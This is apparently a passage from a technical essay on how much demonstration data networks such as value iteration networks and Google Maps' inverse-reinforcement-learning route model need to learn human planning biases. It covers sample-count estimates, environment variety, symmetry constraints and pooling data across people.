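Schleich, Klamt and Behnke (2019), in *Value Iteration Networks on Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, trained VINs on 5,000 mazes with seven tasks in each. The VINs succeeded on 94.5% of tasks in unseen 16×16 mazes and 82.1% in 32×32 mazes. This shows that a VIN can learn to solve mazes if it trains on enough of them, so the failure was probably due mainly to a shortage of data, although the two groups generated their mazes differently. Yang and colleagues' largest training set had only 640 paths, less than a tenth of the number that Tamar and colleagues' VIN had when it trained on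 20% of its data. A VIN with no preset filters evidently starts to generalise somewhere between 40 mazes and a few thousand maps, but these experiments don't show where in that range.

The number of training maps is only a rough guide. In *Integrating Symmetry into Differentiable Planning with Steerable Convolutions*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2022) trained a plain VIN on 10,000 maps, twice as many as Tamar and colleagues used, but it succeeded on only 67% of 15×15 maps. Their setup differed from Tamar and colleagues' in several ways, including the number of directions the agent could move in.

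Training methods matter too. Schleich and colleagues raised a VIN's success on 32×32 grids with random obstacles from 91.7% to 95.3% by changing only the learning-rate schedule, a larger gain than Tamar and colleagues' VIN got from five times as much data. Wang and colleagues trained their 5,000-layer planner on 25,000 mazes and let each path start from any square that could reach the goal, so its training data is closer to Shah and colleagues' full policies than to seven paths per map.

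### Why a bias takes more data than good planning

All these networks learned to imitate shortest-path algorithms, which is easier than learning an unknown bias because researchers can compute as many shortest paths as training requires. The VIN also suits this task unusually well. Its max-pooling layers already pick the best action, so it only has to learn what the actions do and how to interpret the map.

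A biased planner, however, agrees with an unbiased one most of the time. In the five-cell corridor with a reward at each end, the planner that looked three steps ahead differed from the full planner only in cell 2. An observer could watch any number of demonstrations starting from cells 3 and 4 and learn nothing about its short-sightedness.

How much one choice reveals depends on how differently two planners would make it. Suppose an observer starts with even odds between the true planner, which gives the actions probabilities $p$, and a wrong one, which gives them $q$. Each choice raises the logarithm of the odds in favour of the true planner by $D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$ on average, where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The number of choices needed for odds of about 100 to 1 is therefore roughly

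$$n \approx \frac{\ln 100}{D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

Take the noisily rational woman who multiplies the value of a lunch one block away by 0.7, although the correct factor is 0.9. The observer knows what both lunches are worth to her and wants to know which factor she uses:

| Café next to her | Restaurant one block away | Chooses restaurant, factor 0.7 | Chooses restaurant, factor 0.9 | Lunches needed |
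|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 27% | 73% | About 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 99.3% | 99.9% | About 600 |

Her bias is equally large in both rows, but when the café is bad she nearly always walks to the restaurant anyway. This is also an easy version of the problem, because the rewards are known and there are only two candidate planners. A network that has to learn what kind of bias she has must rule out many more candidates.

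### Variety and repetition

An observer who doesn't know the bias can't be sure which junctions would reveal it, so it makes sense to watch people in many places. Watching one junction for longer gives a more precise estimate of how often the woman turns right at that junction, but still provides only one example of how she plans. A network with thousands of weights can fit a single example without learning anything about how she would respond to a change.

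In the corridor, one walk with a smaller near reward would distinguish the planner that looks three steps ahead from the one that discounts heavily, while a thousand more walks from cell 2 with the same rewards would not.

Yang and colleagues' maze experiment shows the same thing in real networks. With enough demonstrated paths, ordinary behaviour cloning succeeded in nearly all the mazes it had trained on, but in 0% of unseen 32×32 mazes.

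A simple calculation illustrates how much variety can matter. Suppose an observer wants to estimate the factor by which someone typically multiplies the value of a more distant lunch. It differs from place to place with a standard deviation of 0.1, because the person uses different rules of thumb, and an estimate from one demonstration has a further random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. With $m$ environments and $n$ demonstrations in each, the standard error of the average is

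$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1^2}{m} + \frac{0.2^2}{mn}}$$

A hundred demonstrations give an error of 0.10 if they all come from one environment, 0.04 if they are split evenly across ten, and 0.02 if each comes from a different environment. More demonstrations in the same environment reduce only the second term, so even a million in one environment would leave the error at 0.10.

By this standard, Shah and colleagues' use of one policy per grid was sensible. But their grids all had the same size, rules of movement and number of rewards. With real people, Assumption 1 would limit how much an observer could vary the environments, because it says that someone plans in the same way only in sufficiently similar environments. Beyond some point, the demonstrations would mix several ways of planning.

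### A route model with 110 million trips

Google Maps has ample variety and repetition in its data. The primary paper on its route model, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes and colleagues, 2023), reports 110 million training trips from a two-week period. If all of them were car trips of average length (13.3 minutes), they would total about 2,800 years of driving.

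All of the model's 360 million parameters describe the reward, so their number doesn't show that the model learned in detail how people plan. Nearly all of them are separate numbers for individual connections in the road network. An average car trip covers about 100 road segments, so the trips provide about 30 observations per parameter, with many more on busy roads and far fewer on quiet ones.

Barnes and colleagues assumed the planner. For the first $H$ steps of a trip, their traveller is noisily rational, and after that the traveller simply follows the best route. The calculation starts from $V_0(s)$, the total reward of the best route from road segment $s$ to the destination, and repeats

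$$V_h(s) = \log \sum_a \exp\left(r(s,a) + V_{h-1}(s')\right)$$

for $h = 1$ to $H$, where $s'$ is the segment that action $a$ leads to. With $H=0$, the traveller always takes the best route. With $H=1$, the formula gives ordinary noisy rationality, and with unlimited $H$ it gives maximum-entropy planning. The researchers tried several horizons, and 10 matched travellers' routes best. They suspect that people weigh up many alternatives for the next stretch of road and only approximate the rest.

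So a dataset of this size was used to choose little more than the planner's horizon and noise level. In the nine test cities, planning with a horizon of 10 matched the traveller's route exactly on 50.3% of car trips, compared with 50.1% for maximum-entropy planning with the same reward model. Assuming that travellers always take the best route gave 46.8%. Making the reward more detailed had a larger effect, since a horizon of 10 with a simple weighted sum of road features matched only 45.5% of trips. These results are some evidence that an approximate model of noise is good enough for recommending routes, but weak evidence about biases in general, because none of the planners compared had a systematic bias.

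More trips of the same kind would not have fixed that. Before training, Barnes and colleagues removed trips that contained loops or were unusually long. This is reasonable for a product that recommends routes, but someone trying to learn how drivers make mistakes would want to keep those trips. All the travellers were also using the app's navigation. Some of them presumably took a route because the app suggested it, and the model would count that as a preference. The researchers acknowledge that the model will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users want.

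They also found a large reward that clearly didn't reflect a preference. A road in Nottingham has a gate that is never closed, but the map wrongly marked the road as private, which gave it a high cost. Drivers used it anyway, so the model learned a large positive reward for the gated segment that cancelled the error. This correction works well for recommending the road, but interpreting the reward as a preference would wrongly imply that drivers like passing through the gate. The data were plentiful enough for the model to fit the map's error very precisely.

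### Data needs compared

The table puts these numbers beside those for approaches that assume a formula or learn only part of the planner.

| Approach | What it estimated | Data | Demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula: Ahn and colleagues | One person's discount rate | 10–20 questions | Real |
| Formula: Evans and colleagues | Preferences and biases from a short list | 3 trips | Invented |
| Formula: Barnes and colleagues | Rewards for roads worldwide | 110 million trips | Real, pooled by region |
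| Partly learned: Banerjee and colleagues | Three biases in what a driver notices | 12 minutes of driving | Simulated |
| Partly learned: Reddy and colleagues | Beliefs about a game's physics | 45 rounds per person | Real |
| Partly learned: Peterson and colleagues | How people value amounts of money | Somewhat over 2,000 choice problems | Real, pooled |
| Learned planner: Shah and colleagues, Algorithm 1 | A whole planner, with known rewards | 7,000 full policies | Simulated |
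| Learned planner: Shah and colleagues, Algorithm 2 | A whole planner and the rewards | 8,000 full policies, plus 7,000 simulated optimal ones | Simulated |

The methods estimated different things, so these figures don't rank them. With Evans and colleagues' model, three trips were enough to tentatively favour one explanation from a list, while the 7,000 policies were used to determine a network's weights. Peterson and colleagues' figure is the number of problems needed for a learned curve to become more accurate than the classic formulas, so a less accurate curve would have needed fewer.

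Still, both rows for a fully learned planner used simulated demonstrators, and every method that worked with one real person's behaviour fixed most of the planner in advance. The Google Maps row also shows that assuming a planner doesn't always keep data needs low, since a sufficiently detailed reward function can use any amount of behavioural data. Nobody appears to have run a fair comparison, which would test all three approaches on the same people and vary the number of demonstrations.

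### Ways to need less human data

In Algorithm 2, the network learns from simulated optimal policies what doesn't depend on the person, such as that walls block movement and that distant rewards are worth less. The human demonstrations then only have to correct the difference between optimal planning and the person's own. This assumes that the person is close enough to optimal for the correction to be small. Researchers could instead simulate people with known biases, as Bourgin and colleagues did for gambles, but unless those biases were similar to the real ones, the human data would have to undo what the network had learned.

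Another option is to build symmetry into the network. If a map turns by 90 degrees, the shortest route turns with it, and the same holds for a mirror image. For any rotation or reflection $g$ and map $M$, a shortest-path planner satisfies

$$\text{Plan}(g \cdot M) = g \cdot \text{Plan}(M)$$

A plain VIN has to learn this from examples. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues replaced its filters with ones that obey the equation automatically, so what the network learns from one map also applies to all eight of its rotated and reflected versions. With the same 10,000 training maps, success rose from 67% to 99% on 15×15 maps and from 58% to 86% on 50×50 maps. Some of the improvement may have come from the symmetric network's larger internal representations. A gated network already solved 99.75% of the 15×15 maps, so it had almost no room to improve. Because the number of training maps was fixed, the experiment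 also doesn't show how many fewer maps a symmetric network needs.

The equation holds for shortest paths, but it can fail for people, as it does for Rabinowitz and colleagues' right-hand wall-followers. In a mirror-image maze, such an agent still follows the wall on its right, so its path is not the mirror image of the original. A planner with reflection built in could not represent this habit, however much data it had. It would have the same problem with a driver who avoids turning across oncoming traffic. Building in only rotations would be safer for the wall-followers, because rotating a maze keeps a right-hand wall on the right.

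Schleich and colleagues got extra demonstrations from each shortest path by picking two points on it and treating the stretch between them as a new demonstration, with the second point as its goal. This is valid for an optimal planner, because any part of a shortest path is itself a shortest path. It can fail for a person who looks only three steps ahead and wanders until the goal comes within range. If the observer extracts two steps of the wandering and labels the end point as the goal, the new demonstration may show the person taking two steps to reach an adjacent square, when they would have gone straight there if it had been their goal. The extra data would wrongly train the network to predict that this person can't find even nearby goals.

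An observer can also collect more information about each decision. Yang and colleagues trained a network on a search algorithm's intermediate steps as well as its chosen moves. The network learned which cells the search visited, in what order, and how it traced the route back. After training on at most 40 mazes, it could solve unseen mazes that neither the VIN nor behaviour cloning could. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) also trains on recorded search steps, using 100 searches in each of 120 mazes.

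With a simulated demonstrator, the researcher can save these steps. Yang and colleagues suggest asking human demonstrators to explain how they reached a decision, but didn't try this. The method would then depend on people reporting their own reasoning accurately. Some inaccurate reports are still useful, such as the predictions made by the students Buehler and colleagues studied.

Combining data from many people would make 7,000 policies much easier to get, since 700 people could provide ten each. This works if they all plan the same way. Suppose half the people at the junction multiply the value of the more distant lunch by 0.7 and half by 0.9. If the nearer lunch is worth 8 and the more distant one, at the restaurant, is worth 10, the first group walks to the restaurant 27% of the time and the second 73%, so overall people go there half the time. An observer fitting one planner to everyone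 would infer a factor of 0.8, which none of them uses.

Barnes and colleagues combined travellers by region, and their regional models predicted routes less well outside their own regions, so travellers' preferences do seem to vary from place to place. They suggest using a hierarchical model to personalise the rewards further. Such a model estimates a group average and how much individuals differ from it, then combines the average with each person's own behaviour. In the simplest version, the weight on a person's own data is

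$$\frac{n}{n + \sigma^2/\tau^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations from that person, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the error in one demonstration, and $\tau^2$ is the variance between people. If $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ is 20, someone with 5 demonstrations gets an estimate that is 20% their own and 80% the group's. With 80 demonstrations, the proportions are reversed. This still assumes that the group is a reasonable guide to the individual, and it would do badly for someone whose bias is rare.

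Meta-learning extends this idea from a single number to a whole planner. The network would first train on demonstrations from many people to learn the prior over planners that Shah and colleagues proposed but did not test. The method assumes that a new person resembles the people in the training data, and that the observer can separate those people's planning from their wants, for example because their rewards are known. It wouldn't reduce the total amount of human data, because the first stage needs demonstrations too, but those don't have to come from the people the assistant will later help.
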